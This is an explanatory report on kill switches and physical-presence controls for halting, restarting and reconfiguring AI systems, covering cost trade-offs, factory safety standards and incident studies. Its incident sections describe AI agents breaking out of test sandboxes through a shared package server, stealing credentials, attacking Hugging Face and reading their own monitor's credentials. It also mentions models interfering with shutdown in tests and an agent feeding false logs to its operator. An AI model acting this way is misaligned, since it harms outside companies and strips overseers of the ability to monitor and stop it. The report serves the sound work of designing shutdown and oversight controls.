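# Physical presence requirements for shutting down and reconfiguring AI systems

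## What physical presence controls are and what they can guard

A physical presence requirement is a rule that some operation on a machine works only if a person is at the machine. Hardware can enforce the rule, for example through a switch that has no remote equivalent. Procedure can also enforce it, for example through a company policy that engineers make certain changes only in the machine room. For AI systems, the relevant operations are stopping the system, letting it run again, and changing the system itself or what it is allowed to do. Staff normally do all of these over a network, often from a different city, and an intruder with their passwords could do the same. A presence requirement prevents remote use of these operations, but it also means that someone has to go to the machine to perform them.

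The question became pressing in 2026 because AI models began breaking into real companies' computers. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in an incident that came to light in July. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu recounted in August that Anthropic then found its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies without authorisation. By mid-September, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder was raising the idea of mandatory kill switches, and a bipartisan bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), was in committee in Congress.

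### How a large AI model runs

An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model used in the experiments in *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), takes up 805 gigabytes, which would fit on a consumer hard drive. During training, developers repeatedly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

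A model's weights have to sit in the memory of the specialised chips that run it, and a model of this size is too big for one chip. Zhu and colleagues split theirs over the four chips of a single server, about 217 gigabytes on each. Other operators spread a model over many more chips. The SGLang Team ran a DeepSeek model on 12 servers with eight chips each (*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs*, 2025). This is possible because designs like DeepSeek's consist largely of "experts", hundreds of sub-networks of which only a few work on any given piece of text. The operator puts different experts on different chips, and the chips pass data back and forth as they compute. Shutting down a model may therefore mean switching off one server or a whole row of cabinets. Zhu and colleagues describe the rack, a cabinet with tens of chips on one very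 fast internal network, as the emerging unit of deployment. NVIDIA's version joins 72 chips, and Google's largest comparable system joins up to 9,216.

A popular model needs many copies, which can be made quickly. With the standard loading software, loading DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto one server's chips took between 45 seconds and two minutes. Zhu and colleagues cut the copying step to about a third of a second when a server that already held the model sent it to as many as eight others in the rack. One use they intend is fault recovery, in which the service starts a replacement when a server fails and loads the weights onto it. Such software can't distinguish a server that a technician has unplugged from one that has failed, so the work may move to another rack unless somebody also stops the software that starts replacements.

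A user's request may also be handled in another country. Serving software takes in requests and sends each one to a copy of the model that has room. *SkyWalker* (2025) notes that providers often run their models in several geographical regions, and proposes putting a load balancer (a program that shares out requests) in each region so that an overloaded region can pass requests to one with spare capacity. Claude, for example, does not run in any single building. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, that Claude was available through all three of the largest cloud companies, and that it was adding capacity in Asia and Europe.

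Beneath this is a second network that users never see. An enterprise server contains a baseboard management controller, an embedded processor that runs its own software independently of the server's main operating system (Singh 2026, *nvidia-pcm*). Staff can use it to turn the power on and off, check the health of the hardware, open a console as if they were sitting at the machine, and replace the firmware, the low-level software stored in the device itself. This independence is useful when a server has crashed, but it also lets anyone with access to the management network turn a server back on after someone has shut it down in software. The Foundation for American Innovation calls these controllers, along with the systems that assign jobs and distribute firmware, the "management plane" of an AI data centre, and warns that a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster.

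### Halt, reset, restart, reconfigure

Suppose an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use websites without supervision, starts probing other companies' computers from a rack in a data centre. The operator on duty can halt the agent by closing the program, disconnecting the rack from the network, or cutting the rack's power. Disconnecting the rack leaves its chips computing, but the agent can no longer act on anyone outside.

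Once pressed, an emergency power button stays in until someone releases it. Releasing it is a reset, which allows the rack to run but doesn't start it. Restarting is a separate step that means powering up the servers, loading the weights and letting requests in. A company could require someone to be at the rack for the reset but let engineers do the restart from their desks, and the rack would still stay off until someone had been there.

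Before restarting, the staff might remove the agent's permission to reach the internet. This would be a reconfiguration, which means any change to the system's weights, instructions, permissions, monitoring or firmware. Reconfiguration is the least visible of the four operations and probably the most routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set-up in which the servers running the model fetch updated weights over the network, straight from the memory of the machines doing the training. Each group of servers pauses, verifies what it has received and adopts the new version. If the verification keeps failing, that group drops out. The system can therefore become, in effect, a different model without anyone going near it. The verification catches damaged transfers, but it does not establish whether a person approved the change.

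### Sufficient local control and necessary presence

If a person in the room can always cut the power to a rack with a switch on its side, regardless of the state of the network, then the switch is a sufficient local control, even if engineers can also shut the rack down from home. If the company removes the engineers' remote power control, so that the switch is the only way to turn the rack off or on, then presence is also necessary.

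The change removes what was probably the company's fastest way of stopping the rack and adds nothing in return, since the switch could already stop it. But the change does protect against unwanted restarts, because an intruder on the management network can no longer undo what a technician has done by hand. A designer can treat stopping and starting separately, so that the switch is one way to stop the rack but is required to restart it.

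If a local control is sufficient to halt a system, anyone who reaches it can halt the system wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Making physical presence necessary delays every action it guards, and prevents the action entirely if nobody can get to the building.

Most of the confusion about "kill switches" comes from mixing up necessary presence and sufficient local control. The objection that a switch is useless if an engineer has to drive to it is about necessary presence. The worry that one angry technician could take down a service that hospitals depend on is about sufficient local control, and adding a remote off-button would only address the first complaint. The experts Hall interviewed also described different devices. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had a sufficient local control in mind when he said that "you literally unplug a cable". Mark Nitzberg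 of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a remote control that needs nobody at the hardware, in which chips stop unless a message from the authorities arrives every minute.

Designers who want to require physical presence mostly use a few standard parts. One is the air gap, which means that a system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. People use the term loosely. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a working group on web certificate security discussed whether its definition should mention wireless links, and TechTarget lists a "logical air gap", in which encryption and access rules separate systems that share a network. A logical air gap does not require presence, because someone with the right privileges can change the rules from anywhere.

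A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys and uses them only under set conditions. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also mentions tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces. If servers accept a command only when it is signed with the HSM's key, and the HSM signs only when someone inserts a card, then the command needs a person in the room with the HSM, however far away the servers are.

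Physical presence controls give power to the people in the room. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure, such as a technician whose family has been threatened. The usual defence is a two-person rule, under which an operation needs two authorised people acting together. NIST's *two-person control* entry also requires each person to be capable of noticing when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised, so a security guard who cannot read the screen would not qualify. A quorum extends the rule to any k out of n named key holders. If three of five are required, the operation can still go ahead when two holders are absent, but two who conspire cannot carry it out by themselves.

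### Levels of intervention and their owners

A switch in the machine room is one of many places to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the fullest recent overview of them. It borrows the idea of a kill switch from refineries and chemical plants, where emergency systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. For AI, it distinguishes levels of intervention that run from the chips and physical infrastructure, through the network, to the software a system uses to act. The levels are meant as a rough guide, not as an exact match for the layers of real systems.

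*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) assigns each level one or more owners, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. The owner need not be the company that made the model. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in someone else's data centre. When the agent goes wrong, the developer has no operational control over it, and the firm sees nothing amiss because the agent is supplying it with false logs. The remaining owner is the data centre operator, which has the switch but had no part in building the agent.

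Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom. This report adds the last column below.

| Response | Who acts | How it can fail | What a person in the machine room could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Very little |
| Disconnecting voluntarily, revoking passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about | Unplug network cables |
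| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control | Stop the copies in that room |
| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Cut the power by hand |
| Forcing a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | One missed path is enough | Unplug the lines into the building |
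| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent is using computers abroad | Switch off the backup supply |

Controls at the same level can differ in breadth as much as controls at different levels. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a network intervention can block a single address or sever connections among many, and that an infrastructure intervention can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Software controls have a similar range. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Governments have had fewer options. In June 2026 an export control directive from the US Commerce Department led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going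 offline, and Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, complained that Washington had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

Feldgoise and colleagues give policymakers a list of what anyone needs to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. Presence controls mainly affect the last two. The owner is whoever controls the room, and a person standing in front of a rack can see that its lights are off, which is better evidence than a status page that an intruder may have altered.

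The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines an off-switch as a mechanism that allows the "effective shutdown" of a system. It gives three reasons why shutdown is difficult. AI systems run on many machines at once. Some do work that cannot just stop, such as driving a car, so another system has to take over safely. A system might also act to prevent people from shutting it down. By this definition, a power switch on one rack is an off-switch only if the system runs entirely on that rack.

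In Hall's article, Vermeer calls a local cut-off technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. A wall switch is a local cut-off, but it can guard more than the machines in the room, depending on what the owner has put under its control. If every copy of a model's weights is encrypted, and the only key is in a hardware security module (HSM) that someone must operate by hand, then a person at one site can decide whether new copies start up anywhere. Copies that are already running have the weights in memory and no longer need the key.

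## Deciding which operations should require someone at the hardware

A designer can decide separately, for each operation that staff perform on an AI system, whether someone must be at the hardware. This is a different question from whether local control is enough to carry out the operation. Most of what staff do falls under six operations.

| Operation | What a wrongful remote command could do | When staff may need it quickly |
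|---|---|---|
| Halt | Take down a service that people depend on | An agent is attacking other companies' computers |
| Restart after an emergency stop | Put a dangerous system back to work before anyone has fixed it | Customers are waiting for a service that staff stopped by mistake |
| Change weights | Replace the model with a tampered one | A new version misbehaves and staff want the old one back |
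| Change instructions or permissions | Alter what the model tells its users, or let it reach the internet | A faulty instruction is producing harmful answers |
| Switch off monitoring | Hide a theft or a runaway agent | The monitoring software is crashing the service |
| Update firmware | Plant code that survives a reinstallation of the software above it | Intruders are already using a flaw that the update repairs |

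Several of these combine two operations that differ in risk and urgency. Removing an agent's internet access is an emergency measure, while granting it can usually wait until morning. Restoring an approved version of the weights is likewise safer than loading a new one, and more often urgent. A single rule for "changing permissions" will either delay the emergency measure by requiring someone at the hardware or let anyone with a password carry out the riskier one.

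### One inequality for every operation

Presence is worth requiring when the losses it prevents in a year are greater than the losses it causes:

f_u · b · L_u > f_e · d · c + k

On the left, f_u is the number of wrongful remote commands a year, b is the share of them that a presence requirement would block, and L_u is the loss from each one. On the right, f_e is how many times a year staff legitimately need the operation in a hurry, d is the hours that presence adds each time, c is the loss per hour of waiting, and k is the yearly cost of running the arrangement, including night shifts and locks. Both sides are in dollars a year.

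The losses should include harm to people outside the company. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. A company that counts only its own legal bills will undervalue both a fast halt and a guarded restart.

In the first example, a company runs AI agents in a data centre and is deciding whether to require presence to halt the system. The figures in this example and the next are illustrative. An intruder or a confused engineer wrongly halts the system by remote command once in five years, and each wrongful halt costs $5 million. Requiring presence would block 90% of these commands, saving 0.2 × 0.9 × $5m = $0.9 million a year. But twice a year, staff have to stop an agent that is doing $10 million of damage an hour, and getting a person to the machine adds an hour. That delay costs 2 × 1h × $10m/h = $20 million a year, excluding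 running costs, so the company should not require presence to halt the system.

The company should, however, require presence for switching off monitoring, because the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose that someone wrongfully switches it off remotely once every 20 years, that requiring presence would block 80% of these attempts, and that the loss is $2 billion because an unmonitored intruder has time to copy the weights or use the agents for his own purposes. The benefit is then 0.05 × 0.8 × $2bn = $80 million a year. Suppose also that staff urgently need to switch monitoring off about once a year, that the trip to the hardware adds two hours at $0.5 million an hour, and that the arrangement costs $3 million a year to run. The cost is then 1 × 2h × $0.5m + $3m = $4 million a year.

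The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others held still, to reverse the answer.

| Input | Halt: value used | Halt: reverses at | Monitoring: value used | Monitoring: reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_u, wrongful commands a year | 0.2 | above 4.4 | 0.05 | below 0.0025 |
| b, share blocked | 0.9 | cannot reverse it | 0.8 | below 0.04 |
| L_u, loss from each | $5m | above $111m | $2bn | below $100m |
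| f_e, urgent uses a year | 2 | below 0.09 | 1 | above 77 |
| d, added delay | 1 hour | below 2.7 minutes | 2 hours | above 154 hours |
| c, loss per hour of delay | $10m | below $0.45m | $0.5m | above $38.5m |
| k, running cost a year | left out | cannot reverse it | $3m | above $79m |

The least certain input in the halt example is probably c. A company whose model only answers customers' questions and cannot act on other computers might well lose less than $450,000 from an extra hour of bad answers. The inequality would then favour requiring presence, but by at most $0.9 million a year, and a couple of extra night-shift technicians could cost that much.

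For agents, $10 million an hour may be too low. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that authorities may need to shut down a data centre rapidly if a rogue AI is running there or an attacker is using an AI for a large cyberattack. The paper considers this fairly straightforward while the AI is confined to data centres, but much harder, perhaps impossible, once it has spread to personal computers. An hour's delay can therefore do more harm than the damage done in that hour, because it may let the AI spread beyond the point where a halt would work. Some models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a company should have a way to halt a model that does not rely on software the model can reach.

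### Why guesses about rare losses decide the answer

A company can time the trip to the machine in a drill and calculate the running cost from its payroll. But it has probably never suffered a $2 billion loss from disabled monitoring, so f_u and L_u in that example are guesses. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the benefit of presence is between $0.8 million and $8 billion a year. The low end is less than the $4 million cost, so the example's conclusion could be wrong.

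Waiting for evidence of how often wrongful commands occur doesn't help much. If they arrive at random at a rate of 0.05 a year, a site has a 61% chance of seeing none in ten years. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 95%. Ten years without one is therefore likely at either rate, although the benefit of requiring someone at the hardware is $80 million a year at the higher rate and $8 million at the lower.

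Reversal points, the values at which the decision would change, are easier to argue about than best estimates. Staff who would never agree on a best estimate can still say whether they believe that wrongful disabling happens less than once in 400 years, or that it would cost less than $100 million. If nobody believes either, the requirement stands, at least until someone suggests that the frequency and cost estimates are both too high.

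The method is also open to abuse, since a large enough imagined loss will justify any rule. Requiring designers to use the same loss for every operation that could lead to the same disaster is a partial check. If blinding the monitors could cost $2 billion, so could a firmware update that blinds them, and the designer has to guard both. An intruder will use whichever route is still open, so guarding only one of two equivalent routes leaves b close to zero.

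By this reasoning, firmware looks much like monitoring. Updates are infrequent, a malicious one could cause enormous loss, and most can wait for a technician, except those that fix flaws intruders are already exploiting. Requiring presence for weight updates is harder. Where servers keep fetching new versions during training, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a person can't walk to the rack for each one. Such a system could instead require presence for changes to the rule that determines which weights the servers accept, since staff change that rule far less often.

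### Easy to stop, harder to start again

Factory machinery has long had a similar arrangement. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. It stays in effect until a person resets it by hand, and no start command may affect what has stopped before then. The reset itself must not start the machine.

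The previous edition, published in 2006 and since withdrawn, allowed a reset only at the place where somebody had triggered the stop, according to the publisher's summary, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. In the 2015 text, a person resets the stop by disengaging the device, for example by unlatching the button. Under both editions, local control is enough to stop the machine, but someone must be present to clear the stop.

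ISO refers designers to IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The commission's standard for emergency-stop buttons does not cover devices without a mechanical latch (IEC, 2026).

One clause in the ISO standard is harder to satisfy with AI. Designers must ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller shouldn't have to think about the production schedule. A technician stopping a rack that serves hospitals would have to consider the effects on them unless the designers had planned for the shutdown. The designers would need to decide which racks each button covers (its "span of control" in ISO's terms) and where the hospitals' requests go when those racks stop. The standard allows a predetermined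 shutdown sequence, so pressing the button could first transfer those requests elsewhere, provided the transfer takes only seconds.

ISO also says an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression, and notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running. In a data centre, that equipment would probably be the cooling and the systems that keep logs for investigators.

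Resetting an AI system after a halt differs from resetting a factory machine. A worker resetting a press can check whether anyone's hand is still inside, but a technician at a rack cannot see whether an agent is still dangerous. Requiring someone at the rack keeps a remote intruder from clearing the stop, but people who have read the logs, and who may be in another city, have to judge whether it is safe to resume. The requirement adds little delay if a technician pressed the button and is already on site. After a remote halt, someone has to travel there while customers wait.

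An emergency stop is also not meant to protect people working on a stopped machine. ISO notes that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. To prevent what the US workplace safety agency, OSHA (2019), calls "unexpected energization, start up or release of stored energy", American factories use a separate practice called lockout/tagout. Before servicing a machine, a worker cuts off its energy supply and fixes a padlock to the switch (lockout) or hangs a warning tag on it (tagout). OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), which introduced the requirement, allows an employer whose equipment can take a lock to use a tag only if the tag protects workers fully.

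Under this rule, the worker who fitted a lock must remove it, and the employer must tell the affected staff before the machine starts. If that worker is unavailable, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a procedure it has already written down and trained people to follow.

A data centre could copy this almost directly. An engineer investigating a runaway agent would put their own padlock on the rack's breaker, so that neither a manager at a desk nor the software that replaces failed servers could power the rack up. The data centre would need to copy the exception too, or one sick engineer could keep a service down for days. A manager in a hurry would also use the exception, so the company should record every use of it.

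### Wrongful halts

A button that anyone can press in an instant will sometimes be pressed by accident. On 29 August 2021, about half of New York's subway trains stopped because the Rail Control Center lost power. The local utility's supply had dipped at 8:25 that evening. According to Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*, everything connected to one of the centre's power distribution units lost power at 9:06 because somebody had pressed the unit's emergency button. WSP's *New York City Transit Rail Control Center Power Outage Issue* (2021), a summary by one of the two engineering firms that investigated, called this the most likely cause, based on the equipment's logs and the manufacturer's assessment. The button had no protective cover. NBC New York reported that the governor's office thought someone might have pressed it by mistake.

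The outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains. *Newsday* reported that many of them climbed down onto the tracks, so emergency crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume. *Mass Transit* attributed part of the delay in restoring power to how the transit agency had organised its maintenance staff.

Requiring presence for halts would have prevented none of this, because whoever pressed the button was standing next to it. In the inequality, b counts only remote commands. Wrongful halts by people on site need other remedies, such as plastic covers, buttons that each shut down less equipment, and staff who know how to restore power.

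Ordinary data centre outages give some idea of what a wrongful halt costs. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, an industry research group, in which 57% of respondents put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000 and one in five put it above $1 million. The $5 million in the halt example is therefore on the high side for a single site. In a separate survey by the same group, 92% of respondents thought human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages, most often because staff had failed to follow procedures.

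These figures may understate the cost at AI sites, which Donnellan and colleagues don't yet cover in detail. They expect a major power failure at a training site could be expensive because of lost work, even if no customer notices. They also see a growing risk that staff will cause disruptions while responding to a security incident. An example would be an operator who halts a healthy system on a false alarm.

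Customers are also becoming more dependent on AI services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which one of four large AI services drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. It found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. A failure now often interrupts a long task inside a business, whereas a year or two earlier it might have interrupted a chat.

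Most people seem able to cope with a few hours without AI services. On 3 September 2026, several of the largest services failed on the same afternoon. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a report in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that Claude had problems for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for a little over two. The magazine remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped.

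In the halt example, requiring physical presence would be worthwhile only if a wrongful halt cost more than $111 million. Wrongfully halting an ambulance dispatch service might cost that much once deaths are counted. Even then, slowing down every halt seems a poor remedy, because the service needs a fallback for ordinary failures anyway, and a good fallback also reduces the loss from a wrongful halt.

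### The change to Grok's instructions

Changing instructions is the hardest of the six operations to classify, because staff do it often and a single edit reaches every user at once. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who got such a reply after asking about a baseball player's salary.

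xAI explained the episode in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions that Grok receives on the social network X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company had a review process for such changes, and the statement says that it "was circumvented". Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee. xAI did not name anyone or explain how the person had got round the review.

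In a similar incident in February, an employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said publicly that the employee had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Fortune (2025) reports that the company reversed the change after users, who could read Grok's instructions, pointed it out.

A presence requirement would have stopped an outsider with a stolen password from making the May change. It might also have deterred an employee at home at three in the morning, who would have had to travel to a building and leave a record at the door, but xAI has not said where the person was. An employee with a pass could have made the change during the next working day. So b is probably modest for this sort of misuse, and the drawback would be considerable, because presence would also slow down repairs.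 Grok dropped the subject within a few hours, according to Platformer, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had restored the earlier instructions. If the repair had needed a trip to a data centre, Grok would have kept raising the subject for longer, unless the rule exempted a return to an approved version.

A second reviewer looks like a better safeguard than requiring someone at the hardware. xAI already had a review process, but somebody bypassed it. The process seems to have lacked a technical barrier to stop the servers from loading instructions without a second person's approval. Such a barrier would probably have stopped both changes, unless the reviewer had been willing to go along with them. Remote approval also takes minutes instead of hours, and the reviewer can be anywhere.

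Requiring someone to be at the hardware could still protect enforced review from being switched off. Switching off review is similar to switching off monitoring, because staff rarely have a good reason to do it, and anyone who does it wrongfully can then change whatever they like.

A working review process also reduces the benefit of requiring presence for other operations. Suppose enforced review already stopped 90% of the wrongful attempts to switch off monitoring in the earlier example. The remaining rate would be 0.005 a year, and presence would save $8 million, still twice its cost. If review stopped 95%, presence would only break even. The designer should estimate f_u with the cheaper safeguards already in place.

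xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. It also promised a monitoring team on duty around the clock and began publishing Grok's instructions for anyone to read. Publication helps only if the published text is the text in use. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the failure did not appear in the published history, which the company was updating by hand.

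Developers can also change what a chatbot says without editing its instructions. The Decoder points to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the instructions had stayed the same. The outlet suspected further training or some adjustment of the outputs. If that is right, a rule requiring physical presence or review only for changes to the instructions would have left an xAI employee at least one other way to get the same result.

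## Working out how much delay is affordable

The delay that a presence requirement adds, d in the inequality, is only part of the time it takes to deal with an emergency. It helps to divide that time into seven parts, because requiring presence lengthens only some of them.

| Part | What happens | Effect of requiring presence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something goes wrong, and eventually an alert reaches a person | None |
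| Verification | Staff work out whether the alert is real and what is causing it | None, if they can read the logs from elsewhere |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders the operation | Little, though people may hesitate to order a long trip |
| Travel | Someone goes to the building | Adds minutes or hours |
| Entry | That person gets past guards, doors and locked cabinets | Longer than logging in |
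| Action | That person carries out the operation | Longer, especially if there are many machines to visit |
| Confirmation | Staff check that the operation worked everywhere | Easier for machines in the room, no different for the others |

The parts can overlap. If a technician sets off as soon as the alert arrives, colleagues can verify it and decide what to do during the drive. The time from the first harm to a confirmed halt is then

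T = detection + max(verification + decision, travel + entry) + action + confirmation

If the technician waits for the order before leaving, the two terms inside the brackets add up instead. Leaving before the order arrives means some wasted trips, since many alerts turn out to be false.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach a shared server called Artifactory to install software packages. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used that server as a message board, broke through it to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find solutions to the test.

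About 1,200 agents were on the message board, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to a letter from Congressman Casar to OpenAI (2026). The times below come from OpenAI, except for the time the attack ended, which comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the victim's account.

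| Time (UTC), 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the research network. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that there is no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings Artifactory down. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
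| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it found in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives up secret data for the first time |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Stolen Hugging Face credentials appear on the message board |
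| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
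| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert of 19 July arrived. The attack had first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's server 199 hours (just over eight days) earlier. Hugging Face had stopped the attack almost six days before the alert. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI got in touch again about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the story.

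Hugging Face had been slow as well. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the attack, noze reports, but nobody raised their priority or connected them during the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a two-day gap between detection and the end of the attack. The intruders had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promises that serious alerts will now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

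OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to act. The one on 27 June is the most instructive because verification worked. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the test continue. A faster shutdown switch would not have helped, because they had decided not to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

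On 19 July, OpenAI decided to stop the test, but the first stops came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm. At 15:59, they took full control of one of the underlying servers. Nobody had to travel to stop the agents, so the whole delay came from verifying, deciding and acting remotely.

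Confirming the shutdown took even longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down. They then found one more version of the main model, which they shut down on 29 July. The agents had also installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Cutting the power at OpenAI would have left that script running, although the agents could no longer have sent it new commands.

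### The 30-minute rule and automated shutdown

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure about the most serious alerts. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that read the model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. So if everything goes to plan, the order to pause comes at most about an hour after the monitors first detect the activity.

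The burden of proof matters more here than the number of minutes. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule requires a reason to continue, and the responders that day had none because the alert was real.

The rule applies to training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all tool use by the more powerful Astra models. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company also says it used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

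People still have to answer the page. OpenAI's technical report describes plans for software that ends a test automatically if the people paged do not respond quickly, and the company's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in a letter of 31 August that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the process still depended on people at that point.

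*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers when people lose control of an AI by accident, and a gradual escalation of measures when the AI is working against them. The July incident had elements of both, since nobody at OpenAI meant it to happen but the agents were breaking through the company's defences.

The obvious drawback of automatic shutdown is false alarms. Suppose the monitors raise one severe alert a week and 95% of them are false. An automatic system would then wrongly halt about 49 runs a year. If each run is an internal test that staff can resume the same day, this hardly matters. But if each is a service with customers, the halts would cost almost $250 million a year at the $5 million per wrongful halt assumed earlier, and waiting half an hour for a person to check each alert starts to look worthwhile.

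An automatic halt is incompatible with a rule that only someone at the hardware may stop the system, but it works with a rule that requires presence only for the reset, as on factory machinery. The agents must also have no access to the software that stops the system. On 19 July they already held credentials belonging to the monitoring system. If they had used those credentials to keep it from detecting their activity, a hand-operated switch would still have worked.

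### Knight Capital, Facebook and CrowdStrike

Three older failures, none of them involving AI, give an idea of how long deciding, getting in and doing the work can take.

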